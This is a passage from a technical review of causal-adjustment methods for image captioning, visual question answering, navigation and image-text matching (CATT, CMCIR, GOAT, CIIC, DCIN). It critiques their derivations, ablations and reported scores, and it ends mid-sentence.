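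Yang and colleagues open with a picture of a person driving a carriage. Many training captions mention a person riding a horse, so a captioner learns to produce "riding" by connecting the person with the horse. It does this for the carriage picture too, and ignores the carriage. They argue that a larger dataset would not help, because the imbalance also exists in the world, where there are more red apples than green ones, for example. In their earlier paper, they had expected unlimited pretraining data to remove the confounder.

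"Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks" suggests that pretraining can make attention worse. It gives three questions for which a network attended to the right region before pretraining and to a wrong one afterwards. One question is about which sport is on a screen, and in the pretraining data "sport" appears with "man" 213 times as often as with "screen". These examples illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

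### How the formula splits into two attention operations

An attention layer works with three sets of vectors, called queries, keys and values. It compares a query q with every key k_i, turns the results into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values v_i:

a_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j), output = Σ_i a_i v_i.

In a captioner, the keys and values come from the image's region features. In top-down attention, the query is the sentence generated so far, and in self-attention it is another region.

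Yang and colleagues interpret the weights as probabilities. Let m be a piece of the input that the layer can select, such as one region. The weight on that region then estimates P(m | x), and an ordinary attention network computes

P(y | x) = Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | m).

The weak point is P(y | m), because an unobserved confounder U leaves the path M ← X ← U → Y open. Snowboards, for example, usually appear with men in the training captions, so a network can learn to write "man" from the snowboard without examining the person. Replacing P(y | m) with P(y | do(m)) closes the path, and the result is the front-door formula:

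P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | m, x′).

The outer average is in-sample because m comes from the current input, and the inner average is cross-sample because x′ ranges over the whole training set. For the snowboard picture, the cross-sample average is meant to combine the person's region with bikes, mirrors and brushes from other pictures, so that only the person remains a reliable clue to the word "man".

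Running the network for every pair of m and x′ would take too long. NWGM moves both averages inside the softmax, which gives softmax(g(m̂, x̂)). Here g is the rest of the network, m̂ is the average selected feature, and x̂ is the average training input. CATT estimates each average with its own attention operation.

| Operation | Queries | Keys and values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample attention | current regions or sentence so far | features of the current input | m̂ |
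| Cross-sample attention | current regions or sentence so far | dictionary built from the training set | x̂ |

Yang and colleagues build the dictionary by grouping all the training features by similarity with the K-means algorithm and taking the centre of each group as an entry. Training then adjusts these entries. The dictionary for the Up-Down captioner has 1,000 entries. The version for a Transformer, a network of stacked attention layers, has one dictionary of 500 image features and another of 500 word embeddings.

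The final predictor receives m̂ and x̂ concatenated into one vector. In the Transformer, the two operations run in parallel through six encoder and six decoder layers, and they share weight matrices so that their outputs stay comparable. Only the first encoder layer and the first decoder layer use the dictionaries. Later cross-sample layers use the previous layer's output, which has one vector for each region or word of the current input.

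As in DICv1.0, the weights on x′ depend on the current input, although the formula uses P(x′). Yang and colleagues again give the reason that x̂ would otherwise be constant. The more strongly the attention favours entries that resemble the current input, the more of the adjustment this undoes, but they do not measure how strong that preference is.

### Results for captioning and question answering

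The table gives CIDEr and CHAIR scores, accuracy for gender, attribute and action words, and overall accuracy on a VQA2.0 test set. All columns except CIDEr are percentages. Later papers usually cite a CIDEr of 131.7 and a CHs of 9.7, which are correct and are for the Transformer version.

| Model | CIDEr | CHs | CHi | Gender | Attribute | Action | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 125.3 | 13.5 | 8.9 | 77 | 41 | 52 | 65.67 |
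| Up-Down with CATT | 128.3 | 10.7 | 7.2 | 85 | 51 | 60 | 67.26 |
| Transformer | 128.5 | 12.1 | 8.1 | 82 | 47 | 55 | 69.82 |
| Transformer with CATT | 131.7 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 92 | 56 | 64 | 71.27 |

Adding CATT to the Transformer reduces the number of captions that mention an object not in the image by about 120 out of 5,000 test captions. This difference is roughly four standard errors, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

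On Up-Down, CATT does about as well as DICv1.0, which had a CIDEr of 128.2 and a CHs of 10.2. CATT uses no outside knowledge, which suggests that the ConceptNet facts were not essential to DICv1.0's result.

In question answering, accuracy improved most on questions about numbers, rising by 4.75 points for Up-Down and 2.75 for the Transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to better attention, since a model has to attend to every relevant object to count them. This explanation is reasonable, but better counting is not obviously evidence of less confounding.

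They also pretrained LXMERT, a larger network for images and text, with CATT in its attention layers. It reached 73.04% accuracy on VQA. Without CATT, LXMERT scored 72.18% when they ran the original code and 72.54% in the original publication. The version with CATT also scored slightly higher than UNITER (72.91%), which was pretrained on 4.2 million images instead of 180,000. Adding two techniques from UNITER, a different masking scheme and more regions per image, raised the score to 73.63%. These techniques are unrelated to causal adjustment and added 0.59 points, compared with the 0.86 points that CATT added over the rerun baseline.

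### The ablations

Yang and colleagues varied the dictionary's starting values, its size and the sharing of weights.

| Version | CIDEr | VQA, Transformer (%) | VQA, LXMERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CATT | 128.5 | 66.29 | 69.52 |
| Random starting dictionary | 129.8 | 66.56 | 69.81 |
| Separate weights for the two operations | 130.6 | 66.94 | 70.05 |
| 100 entries | 131.1 | 67.02 | 70.12 |
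| 200 entries | 131.4 | 67.21 | 70.29 |
| 500 entries | 131.7 | 67.33 | 70.40 |

A dictionary that starts as random vectors still provides 1.3 points of the 3.2-point CIDEr gain. These vectors initially contain no image information, so this part of the gain may come from having more trainable vectors, although training could also turn them into useful image features. The remaining 1.9 points depend on starting from real features. In VC R-CNN, by contrast, the captioner performed worse with a random dictionary than with plain detector features.

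No version without the intervention has exactly as many parameters as CATT. The closest evidence favours CATT. The version with shared weights, which adds only the dictionaries to the Transformer's parameters, beats the version with separate weights, which adds many more. Size alone therefore does not explain the gain, but the second stream of attention might. A control without the intervention could run that stream on the current image's own features. It would also help to know how much added memory of any kind contributes, since M2 Transformer, a captioner with extra memory and no causal adjustment, scored 131.2.

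Scores rise slightly with the size of the initial dictionary in all three columns, and also on the two other tests that Yang and colleagues ran. With the weights P(x′), size would make no difference to x̂, because weighting each K-means centre by its group's share of the data gives the mean of the whole training set, whether there are 100 groups or 500. The pattern suggests that the network benefits from looking up entries that suit the current input, which is where the design departs from the formula.

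*Causality is all you need* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a later question-answering network that combines blocks of plain attention, backdoor adjustment and front-door adjustment. Its front-door block uses the same kind of dictionary as CATT. The full network scored 71.20% on VQA2.0, while versions with only one type of block averaged 69.35%. Xu and colleagues report only that average, so their result doesn't provide the missing comparison between the front-door block and plain attention.

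### Whether attended features can serve as a mediator

A mediator has to influence the outcome. In the training data, the outcome is a word that a person wrote before any network attended to the picture, so the attended features cannot have influenced it. Once the image is known, these features also add no information about the word, so P(y | m, x′) = P(y | x′) and the inner sum of the formula equals P(y). If 2% of all words in a given position were "fork", an exact calculation would give "fork" a probability of 2% for every image, whether or not it showed a fork.

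One could instead define the outcome as the word the trained network produces. Attention does influence that word, but the network has the same weights for every image, and nothing else outside the input affects its prediction. There is therefore no confounder, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x).

Yang and colleagues' graph raises a further problem. In it, common knowledge such as "person can ride horse" influences both the image and the set of objects that a detector can find, and these objects influence the caption. If attention selects from the detected objects, the confounder affects the mediator by a route that bypasses the image, which violates the second front-door condition. If the objects are separate from the mediator, part of the image's effect on the caption bypasses the mediator, which violates the first. CATT uses the standard front-door formula, without the correction that *Deconfounded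 Image Captioning* added for its confounded mediator. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) develops a separate method for such cases.

Image features can also reach later layers without being selected by attention, because each attention layer in the Transformer has a residual connection that adds the layer's input to its output. Like the direct connection in DICv1.0, this violates the first condition. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) describes a more lenient reading in which the formula gives the effect of only the component of the treatment that works through the mediator. On that reading, CATT could aim to estimate the effect of only the attended part of an image, but this is a narrower quantity than the P(y | do(x)) in the CATT paper.

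*An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that researchers have rarely applied front-door adjustment in empirical work. On either reading, CATT has trouble meeting the overlap requirement, because the feature vector of a particular person would have to occur in many different pictures, but it normally occurs in only one. No annotator has captioned that person beside a mirror from another photograph, so the network has to extrapolate for nearly every combination in the cross-sample average.

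### Video questions and navigation

Two later systems use backdoor adjustment for the confounders they treat as observed and front-door adjustment for the rest. One is CMCIR, which Liu, Li and Lin (2022) introduced in *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering*. It answers questions about events in videos, such as how a traffic accident could have been prevented, and applies backdoor adjustment to the question and front-door adjustment to the video.

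For the question, CMCIR uses subject, action and object phrases as the confounder values and weights them by their frequency in the dataset. It also includes the whole question as a value, so the confounder partly coincides with the treatment. For the video, CMCIR draws entries at random from a dictionary of 512 clusters, then weights them with attention. The random draw brings the calculation closer to P(x′), but the attention weights again depend on the current video.

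*Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division to an agent that follows written instructions through photographed houses. The observed confounders are room types and keywords in the instructions, such as "right" and "kitchen". The unobserved ones include decoration styles, sentence patterns and trends in the routes. The system, GOAT, succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal.

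Treating the keywords as confounders is questionable, because an agent told to turn right should turn right. Computing the adjusted sum also requires specifying what the agent should do when the instruction is to turn right but the keyword is "left", a combination that makes little sense.

| Version | CMCIR accuracy (%) | GOAT success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adjustment | 37.42 | 75.27 |
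| Backdoor only | 37.68 | 76.37 |
| Front-door only | 37.71 | 76.50 |
| Both | 38.58 | 77.82 |

The CMCIR figures come from SUTD-TrafficQA, a set of questions about traffic videos on which the best earlier system scored 37.05%. CMCIR exceeds that score even without the adjustments. Each adjustment alone adds fewer than 20 correct answers out of 6,622, and the two together add about 77. Cutting the number of attention heads (the parallel attention operations in each layer) from eight to four lowers accuracy to 37.51%, almost as much as removing both adjustments.

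On another dataset, MSVD-QA, CMCIR scored 43.7%, compared with 39.0% for the best earlier system. With older visual features like that system's, CMCIR scored 40.3%, so most of its lead came from better features. In the ablation, the two adjustments accounted for 1.7 points.

GOAT's gain of 2.55 points is about 60 of 2,349 instructions, all set in 11 houses the agent had not seen in training. The gain depends heavily on how GOAT computes the backdoor weights. The best version uses attention for keywords and counted frequencies for rooms. Using counted frequencies for both, which follows the formula, gave 75.22%, slightly below the version with no adjustment. Using attention for both gave 75.95%, less than front-door adjustment alone. Wang and colleagues compared these options on the same 11 houses for which they report the gain, so the best result is probably somewhat inflated.

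The room adjustment adds only a constant vector when it uses counted frequencies. Yet removing it lowered the success rate by 1.81 points, more than removing any other single adjustment. Either the removal also took out useful layers, or retraining alone can change the score by nearly two points. On a separate test set of 4,173 instructions, GOAT reached 74.57%, compared with 73% for the best earlier systems, but Wang and colleagues report no ablation on that set.

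## The interventional object detector and decoder for captioning (2022)

Liu and colleagues use only backdoor adjustment in CIIC (causal inference based image captioning), the captioner from the cake and spoon example, whereas CMCIR and GOAT use backdoor adjustment for some confounders and front-door adjustment for others. CIIC applies backdoor adjustment in an interventional object detector (IOD), which produces extra region features, and again in an interventional decoder, which chooses the words. It therefore corrects both the features, as VC R-CNN does, and the decoder, as DICv1.0 does.

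### Two confounders instead of one dataset

Yang and colleagues chose front-door adjustment for DICv1.0 because they considered their confounder, the pretraining dataset, inaccessible. Liu and colleagues object that a whole dataset is hard to divide into values, and replace the dataset with two narrower confounders. The visual confounder is what surrounds an object in the picture, such as the cake beside a fork. The linguistic confounder is what surrounds a word in the sentence. Once a caption contains "cake", "fork" becomes a likely word whatever the picture shows. Object classes can represent the visual context and vocabulary words the linguistic context, so the backdoor sum is taken over a definite list of values.

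This removes the need for a mediator and for the front-door conditions that DICv1.0 and CATT fail to meet. But the adjustment depends on how well the two lists cover the real confounders. A birthday party, for instance, affects both what is on the table and how people describe it, but no single class or word represents the party. Liu and colleagues did not build a front-door version of CIIC, so their results do not show whether backdoor or front-door adjustment works better on the same captioner.

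### The interventional object detector

An ordinary Faster R-CNN sends each region's vector x to two small layers. One predicts the class of the object and the other corrects the edges of the box. The IOD keeps both and adds a second class prediction:

1. The network computes the vector x for a region.
2. A pretrained classifier gives a probability P(y_i | x) for each of the n classes.
3. The IOD multiplies each row z_i of the confounder dictionary by the probability of its class and computes (1/n) Σ_i P(y_i | x) z_i.
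4. It joins this average to x, and a new classifier predicts the class of the region from the joined vector.

Each dictionary row is the average region feature of one class, as in VC R-CNN. The factor 1/n treats all classes as equally common. Liu and colleagues train the detector on the second prediction and then use only x, which has 1,024 numbers, as the new feature.

Unlike VC R-CNN, the IOD predicts the class of the region itself, so it can also learn from pictures with a single object. This is simpler, but it changes what the dictionary weights mean. Suppose the first classifier gives a half-hidden piece of cutlery a probability of 0.7 for fork, 0.2 for knife and 0.1 for spoon. The average then contains only the fork, knife and spoon vectors, and would include cake only if the classifier gave the cutlery some probability of being cake.

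Yet cake is the confounder in the paper's own example. The backdoor formula would weight it by P(cake) for every region, or by 1/80 if all 80 MS-COCO classes counted equally. The IOD's weights instead depend on the input, like the other systems' attention weights. They also don't measure the confounder, since they estimate what the region is rather than what lies around it.

The network computes the average from x, so the average adds no information about the picture to what x already contains. In effect, the second classifier receives the region together with a summary of how such objects usually look. Including the average may still change what the network learns to store in x, but nothing in the design ensures that this change removes information about the surroundings.

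Liu and colleagues support their account with a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors close together. Fork and cake vectors overlap when they come from Faster R-CNN and separate when they come from the IOD, and the same happens with skis and people. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the IOD removes the visual confounder, but a detector that was just better at telling the classes apart would produce the same plot. A more direct test would be to predict from fork vectors alone whether a cake was nearby. If the intervention worked, this should be harder with IOD features than with Faster R-CNN features.

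It is also unclear how much confounding the IOD has to remove. Its causal graph has an arrow from the visual context to the class label, which Liu and colleagues justify by noting that context affects a classifier's output. But the training labels come from people, who will identify a clearly visible fork correctly whether or not there is cake beside it. The arrow is more plausible for small or half-hidden objects.

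### An encoder for two sets of features

CIIC uses the IOD features alongside the standard ones, which contain more information about colours and other attributes. The two sets do not match. They come from different boxes, and a standard vector has 2,048 numbers. The encoder first converts all the vectors to 512 numbers. Each standard region then attends to the other standard regions (self-attention) and, separately, to the 100 IOD regions in which the detector is most confident (cross-attention). The encoder adds both results to the region's original vector:

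F = LayerNorm(X_F + SelfAttention(X_F) + CrossAttention(X_F, X_I)).

Here X_F stands for the standard features and X_I for the IOD features, and LayerNorm rescales the sum to a stable size. The result passes through another small network, and the process repeats in the next layer. The main experiments use six layers.

The IOD is supposed to keep information about the cake out of the fork's vector, but the encoder lets the fork's region attend to the cake's region, which may mix some of that information back in. Wang and colleagues advised against feeding VC R-CNN features into self-attention for a similar reason. The encoder also uses the standard features, which Liu and colleagues regard as confounded.

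A captioner has to mix information about different objects to write, for example, that a fork lies next to a cake, so mixing is not necessarily harmful. But because of this mixing, cleaner region features do not guarantee a less confounded caption, which is presumably why CIIC intervenes again in the decoder.

### A decoder with two dictionaries

At each step, the decoder works with three vectors. The vector h₁ summarises the words written so far. It guides attention over the picture, which selects the visual features V. The decoder then merges V and h₁ into h₂, from which it predicts the next word W. In the causal graph, the visual context D₁ influences V and W, and the linguistic context D₂ influences h₁ and W. Liu and colleagues intervene on V and h₁ together:

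P(W | do(V), do(h₁)) = Σ_d₂ P(d₂) Σ_d₁ P(d₁) P(W | V, h₁, d₁, d₂).

After the intervention, the decoder can still use earlier words because the path from h₁ through h₂ to W remains open. For example, "a piece of" can still make a noun more likely. The adjustment is meant to remove only the association that comes from D₁ and D₂.

The visual dictionary has one row for each object class, and each row is again an average region feature. The linguistic dictionary consists of word embeddings, apparently one for every word in the captioner's vocabulary. Learned matrices bring both to the same size. The decoder compares h₂ with every row, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the rows of each dictionary. A linear layer then combines the two averages with h₂. As in DICv1.0, the weights depend on the current input to give the network more representation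 power.

The formula weights each pair of visual and linguistic contexts by P(d₁)P(d₂). The correct weight is the joint probability P(d₁, d₂), which equals this product only if the two contexts are independent. They are independent in the graph but not in the data, because people write "cake" when they see cake. Suppose half the pictures show cake and half show soup, and the caption names the right food in 90% of cases. Each matching pair of picture and word then makes up 45% of the data, and each mismatched pair 5%. The product gives all four pairs a weight of 25%, so the mismatched pairs get half the total weight even though they are only a tenth of the data.

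The lookup in the linguistic dictionary may also strengthen a guess that h₂ already contains. It compares h₂ with the embedding of every word, much as an output layer does when it predicts the next word. If h₂ already favours "fork", the row for "fork" may therefore receive the largest weight. The three DeVLBert designs with separate x and y excluded the matching row to prevent this, but CIIC does not.

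Liu and colleagues insert the module into every decoder layer. The module relies on NWGM, which approximates an average of word probabilities, but only the last layer leads directly to word probabilities. In the earlier layers, the dictionary averages are extra inputs with no corresponding step in the derivation.

### What the modules add

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of CIIC on the usual 5,000 MS-COCO test images, after training on human captions alone. The baseline is a six-layer Transformer with standard features. Some versions also use GloVe, a set of word embeddings that is trained on a large body of text and is unrelated to causal adjustment.

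| Version | CIDEr | CHs (%) | CHi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 114.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| With GloVe | 115.9 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| With interventional decoder | 116.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| With decoder and GloVe | 117.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| With IOD features | 117.5 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| With IOD features and GloVe | 117.9 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| With IOD features and decoder | 118.3 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| With all three (CIIC) | 119.0 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

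The complete system gains 4.9 CIDEr points and mentions an absent object in about 155 fewer captions. The decoder alone adds a modest 1.9 CIDEr points and lowers CHs by 0.7. GloVe, an ordinary set of word vectors, adds 1.8 points and lowers CHs by 0.5, so it is almost as useful as the causal module. Together they add 3.0 points, less than the sum of their separate gains, so they may partly do the same job, since both bring information about words into the decoder.

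Adding the decoder to a model that already uses IOD features reduces the number of captions that mention objects absent from the image by only about 10, or by about 30 if both versions use GloVe. The choice of test images gives each of these CHs values a standard error of about 0.3 points, so neither difference is conclusive.

A separate test varied the number of layers in the version with the decoder and GloVe. CIDEr was 114.1 with one layer, 116.5 with two, 117.0 with four and 117.1 with six. Two layers with the interventional decoder did slightly better than six layers with GloVe alone. This is some evidence that the decoder helps, although all these figures come from single runs.

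The IOD features account for most of the fall in hallucination, from 8.4% to 5.8% of captions. But this version adds a second detector, an encoder with cross-attention, and the intervention together. The table has no non-interventional control with the same encoder and features from an ordinary second detector.

Such a control matters because the IOD is trained on the same 80 object classes that CHAIR checks. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed a similar effect with an older captioner, Neural Baby Talk, whose detector was also trained on MS-COCO. Its CHs was 7.4%, compared with 8.3% for a version of Up-Down whose detector was trained on Visual Genome, even though Up-Down had the higher CIDEr (113.7 against 105.1). They suggest that training on the MS-COCO boxes explains the difference. In the VC R-CNN experiments, plain detector features lowered AoANet's CHs by 3.1 points without any causal adjustment,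 more than the 2.6 points the IOD features achieve here.

The choice of training images could also have improved the scores. Wang and colleagues removed the captioning test images before training their detector. Liu and colleagues trained the IOD on MS-COCO and do not mention removing any images. If the detector had been trained on the annotated boxes of the test images, both CIDEr and CHAIR would look better than they should.

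### The same features without the intervention

Liu and colleagues ran a non-interventional control in another experiment, where they trained their detector without the adjustment and added its features to three captioners. They computed all the features from the same boxes, so they could join the vectors without needing the special encoder or the interventional decoder. They trained each captioner on human captions as usual, then directly for CIDEr. The table gives the CIDEr scores.

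| Region features | Transformer | Up-Down | AoANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard features | 128.6 | 120.1 | 129.8 |
| IOD features alone | 120.7 | 116.3 | 119.1 |
| Standard and non-interventional features | 130.3 | 125.9 | 130.6 |
| Standard and IOD features | 131.0 | 129.5 | 130.8 |

In all three columns, most of the gain comes from adding a second detector's features. The intervention adds 0.7 points for the Transformer, 3.6 for Up-Down and 0.2 for AoANet. For comparison, when Wang and colleagues reran the official AoANet code, their score was 1.4 points below the published result. Without repeated runs, the 0.2-point gain is far too small to interpret, and the 0.7-point gain is not much easier to interpret.

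The large gain for Up-Down would be the best evidence for the IOD, but it is unclear where the control row for Up-Down came from. The row lists a CIDEr of 125.9 and scores of 37.5, 28.0 and 58.3 on BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L, which also measure overlap with human captions. Wang and colleagues had published the same four scores in 2020 for Up-Down with their own plain detector features, and two separate training runs would rarely agree on all four.

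The row was probably copied rather than rerun, but nothing in the paper confirms or rules this out. Liu and colleagues describe the features as coming from the IOD trained without intervention and do not credit the numbers to anyone else. Their control row for AoANet differs from the earlier one, but this is less informative because Wang and colleagues had removed a self-attention module from their AoANet.

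If the Up-Down row is a copy, the 3.6-point gap is between detectors and captioners trained by two different teams. Wang and colleagues trained their detector on hand-drawn boxes and removed the part of Faster R-CNN that proposes boxes, whereas the IOD follows the usual design. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap. Oddly, the other three scores in the row with IOD features (39.0, 28.8 and 58.8) are the same as those for Up-Down with DICv1.0 in another of the paper's tables, but the CIDEr scores differ.

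The IOD features also do slightly worse than the VC R-CNN features they were meant to simplify. Up-Down scored 130.5 with VC R-CNN features and 129.5 with IOD features. AoANet scored 131.6 with VC R-CNN features, even without its self-attention module, and 130.8 with IOD features. Predicting the region's own class is easier to implement, but these results do not suggest that it produces better features for captioning.

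Every captioner scored between 3.8 and 10.7 points lower with the IOD features alone than with the standard features. This is unsurprising, since the standard detector learned many more classes, as well as attributes. The table does not include a fairer comparison, between the IOD features alone and the non-interventional features alone, which would show whether the intervention improves the features themselves or only makes them a better supplement to the standard ones.

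### The final scores and their baselines

After training for CIDEr, the complete CIIC reaches 133.1. The other systems in the table also received this training.

| Captioner | CIDEr | CHs (%) | CHi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 120.1 | 13.7 | 8.9 |
| Transformer | 128.6 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Up-Down with DICv1.0 | 128.8 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| Transformer with CATT | 131.7 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| CIIC without GloVe | 132.6 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
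| CIIC | 133.1 | 7.7 | 4.5 |

The feature experiment allows a rough breakdown of CIIC's 4.5-point CIDEr gain over the Transformer. Ordinary extra features account for 1.7 points and the intervention in the detector for 0.7. The special encoder and the interventional decoder together add 1.6, and GloVe adds the last 0.5. CIIC scores 0.3 points higher than X-Transformer, which uses a different kind of attention and no causal adjustment, but 0.2 points lower without GloVe.

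On the official MS-COCO server, the margins are smaller. With 40 reference captions per image, CIIC scores 129.2, compared with 128.8 for CATT and 128.4 for DICv1.0.

The hallucination result looks stronger. CHs falls from 12.1% to 7.7%, or by about 220 captions out of 5,000. But the baseline figures also appear to come from earlier papers. Yang and colleagues reported the same 12.1% and 8.1% for the Transformer they compared with CATT, although that Transformer had a CIDEr of 128.5 instead of 128.6. The figures for Up-Down match those that Yang and colleagues measured for DICv1.0's baseline, a retrained Up-Down with a CIDEr of 125.3, but the CIIC table pairs these CHAIR scores with the original model's CIDEr of 120.1.

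Borrowing baselines is common, but it is risky here because CHAIR scores for the same design vary between teams. Rohrbach and colleagues tested the publicly released Up-Down with region features, also trained for CIDEr. It scored 120.6 on CIDEr and 10.4% on CHs, 3.3 points below the 13.7% in the table. This gap between two versions of one captioner is three quarters as large as CIIC's improvement over the Transformer.

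The ablation after training on human captions is therefore better evidence that CIIC names fewer absent objects, because all its rows come from one set of experiments. In that ablation, CHs fell by 3.1 points instead of 4.4.

### Gender, actions and training time

CHAIR misses the error when a caption calls a woman a man, because it maps both words to the class "person". So Liu and colleagues also checked whether the captions' gender and action words agreed with the human captions. The table gives these results, again after training on human captions only, and the time taken by ten passes through the training data on one Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

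| Version | Gender accuracy (%) | Action accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 62.0 | 69.0 | 2.7 |
| With interventional decoder | 63.5 | 71.8 | 3.4 |
| With IOD features | 66.2 | 74.2 | 3.7 |
| CIIC | 68.4 | 75.3 | 4.2 |

CIIC gains just over 6 percentage points on both measures and takes about 1.6 times as long to train. The paper reports the gains as relative increases of 10.3% and 9.1% over the baseline. As with hallucination, the IOD features help more than the decoder, and there is no control with non-interventional features.

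These accuracies are not comparable with those for CATT. Yang and colleagues reported 82% for gender and 55% for actions with a plain Transformer, which is much higher on gender and much lower on actions than the baseline here. The training stage may explain part of the difference, but the two teams probably also used different word lists or averaged the results differently.

Liu and colleagues also trained CIIC on MSCOCO-Bias, a set of pictures that *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used to study gender errors. A picture counts as showing a woman if at least one of its human captions contains "woman" and none contains "man", and the reverse for men. The set has roughly three pictures of men for every picture of a woman. The error rate is the share of captions that name the wrong gender, and neutral words such as "person" do not count as errors.

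CIIC's error rate was 8.5%, compared with 12.5% for the plain Transformer. Burns and colleagues had already achieved a larger reduction, from 12.83% to 7.02%, on an older captioner and without a confounder dictionary. Their method, Equalizer, covers the person in copies of the training pictures and penalises the captioner if it still gives one of the words "man" and "woman" a higher probability than the other. A second penalty discourages similar probabilities for the two words when the person is visible. Equalizer needs an outline of each person for training, and it slightly lowered caption quality (METEOR fell from 25.2 to 24.3). But it targets the problem directly, because covering the person tests whether the captioner relies on the surroundings.

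The other result on MSCOCO-Bias is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report a "gender ratio" of 0.426 for CIIC and 0.280 for the Transformer and treat the higher value as better. If this ratio is the number of captions about women divided by the number about men, the best value is the true ratio in the test pictures, which they do not state. If the pictures showed three men for every woman, the true ratio would be 0.33, and CIIC would be further from it than the Transformer. Burns and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting the distance from the true ratio.

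MSCOCO-Bias is also limited as a test of deconfounding because its test pictures have about the same imbalance as its training pictures. Guessing "man" for a person on a snowboard will usually be right in both. Burns and colleagues therefore made a balanced test set with 500 pictures of each gender. Their baseline's error rate rose to 19.3% on it, while Equalizer's rose only to 8.1%.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, went further and chose test pictures in which each kind of object appears about equally often with women and with men. The captioners they tested had an average error rate of 7.7% on the ordinary pictures and 12.1% on the balanced ones. One captioner's error rate rose from 5.5%, among the lowest on the ordinary pictures, to 15.3%. CIIC has no published result on either balanced set, so its lower error rate could mean it relies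 less on context or recognises people better.

### Remaining bias and the effect of reward training

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CIIC does not remove all confounding. They attribute this partly to the dictionaries, which only approximate the real confounders, and suggest learning the dictionaries during training. They also note that CIIC treats every word the same way, although a word like "fork" depends on the picture much more than "of" does.

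The paper's examples include failures. One picture shows a tattooed woman sitting on a suitcase in a forest. The Transformer's caption described her as sitting in the grass with a cell phone. CIIC's caption correctly mentioned the suitcase but still described her as talking on a cell phone, though the human caption doesn't mention a phone.

The limitation with the largest measured effect is the second training stage, which rewards the captioner for a high CIDEr score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this stage may cause bias and so works against the intervention. It raised CIIC's CIDEr from 119.0 to 133.1, but it also raised the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image (CHs) from 5.3% to 7.7%, or about 120 more captions.

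Rohrbach and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the captioners they tested and suspect that CIDEr does not penalise captions enough for mentioning absent objects. The reward is also based on training pictures in which cake and forks appear together. When the captioner is unsure about a piece of cutlery beside a cake, "fork" will usually get a higher reward than "spoon", so reward training can strengthen the association that the adjustment is meant to weaken.

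Tang and colleagues compared four captioners before and after reward training and found that gender errors rose too. In three of them, the share of women described as men rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points, and in the fourth, errors about men rose by 4.2 points. TopDown's error rate for women rose from 9.0% to 15.1%, while its CIDEr score improved by almost 10 points.

Reward training has a large effect on CHs compared with the causal modules. CIIC with reward training has a CHs of 7.7%, only slightly better than the 8.4% of the plain Transformer without it. Stopping CIIC's training after the first stage would reduce mentions of absent objects but lower the CIDEr score by 14.1 points.

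## Deconfounded image-text matching (2023)

In October 2023, Li, Su and colleagues presented the Deconfounded Causal Inference Network (DCIN) in *Towards Deconfounded Image-Text Matching with Causal Inference*. DCIN brought CIIC's visual and linguistic confounders into image-text matching. For a photograph of children at a cookout, the matching model that DCIN extends wrongly retrieved a caption about children eating snacks at school. The training data link children with schools far more often than with cookouts. DCIN retrieved "Four young teens having fun at a cookout".

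### Confounding within and across modalities

If pictures of children often include schools, a network may learn features for a child that also suggest a school, and the word "child" may come to suggest "school" in the same way. Both are confounding within one modality, or kind of data (here images or text). Confounding across modalities occurs when an image of a child raises the score of the word "school".

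The causal graph has an image V, a text T, a visual confounder D₁ and a linguistic confounder D₂. Each confounder has an arrow to both V and T. The arrows D₁ → V and D₂ → T represent confounding within a modality, while D₁ → T and D₂ → V represent confounding across the two. For a search that starts from an image, the backdoor formula is

P(T | do(V)) = Σ_d₂ P(d₂) Σ_d₁ P(d₁) P(T | V, d₁, d₂).

Retrieval also goes from text to image. A search for "child at a cookout" should not return a picture of a school playground, so Li and colleagues want to estimate P(V | do(T)) as well, with the roles of image and text exchanged.

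### Can the arrows run both ways?

The DCIN graph contains V → T and T → V to make both interventions meaningful. These two arrows form a cycle, but *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) defines the backdoor criterion for a directed acyclic graph.

People wrote the Flickr30k and MS-COCO captions for existing photographs, so the natural arrow is V → T. Dropping the opposite arrow, T → V, makes the target P(V | do(T)) useless for search. Rewriting a caption by hand does not change the photograph, so P(V | do(T)) = P(V), and a search engine that used this quantity would rank the photographs in the same order for every query. Adjusting for the confounders with the backdoor formula does not give this target either, because T ← V is itself a backdoor path that neither confounder blocks.

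Ordinary retrieval doesn't have this difficulty, because P(T | V) and P(V | T) both follow from the joint distribution of images and captions, whichever way the causal arrow points. Yang and colleagues note in the supplement to their captioning paper that information can pass along a causal arrow in both directions. Retrieval in both directions therefore doesn't require images and captions to cause each other, unless the do-operator is used for both.

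A third possibility is that neither causes the other. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) studies CLIP, a widely used model that turns images and sentences into comparable vectors, and models an image and its caption through a shared latent variable. On such a graph, the shared content is a common cause, and adjusting for it completely would remove the connection that retrieval depends on. The designer of a matching method therefore has to choose which common causes to keep. DCIN's confounders are frequent objects, properties and actions, which are also what captions are usually about.

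DCIN sidesteps the question in practice by computing a single score for both directions:

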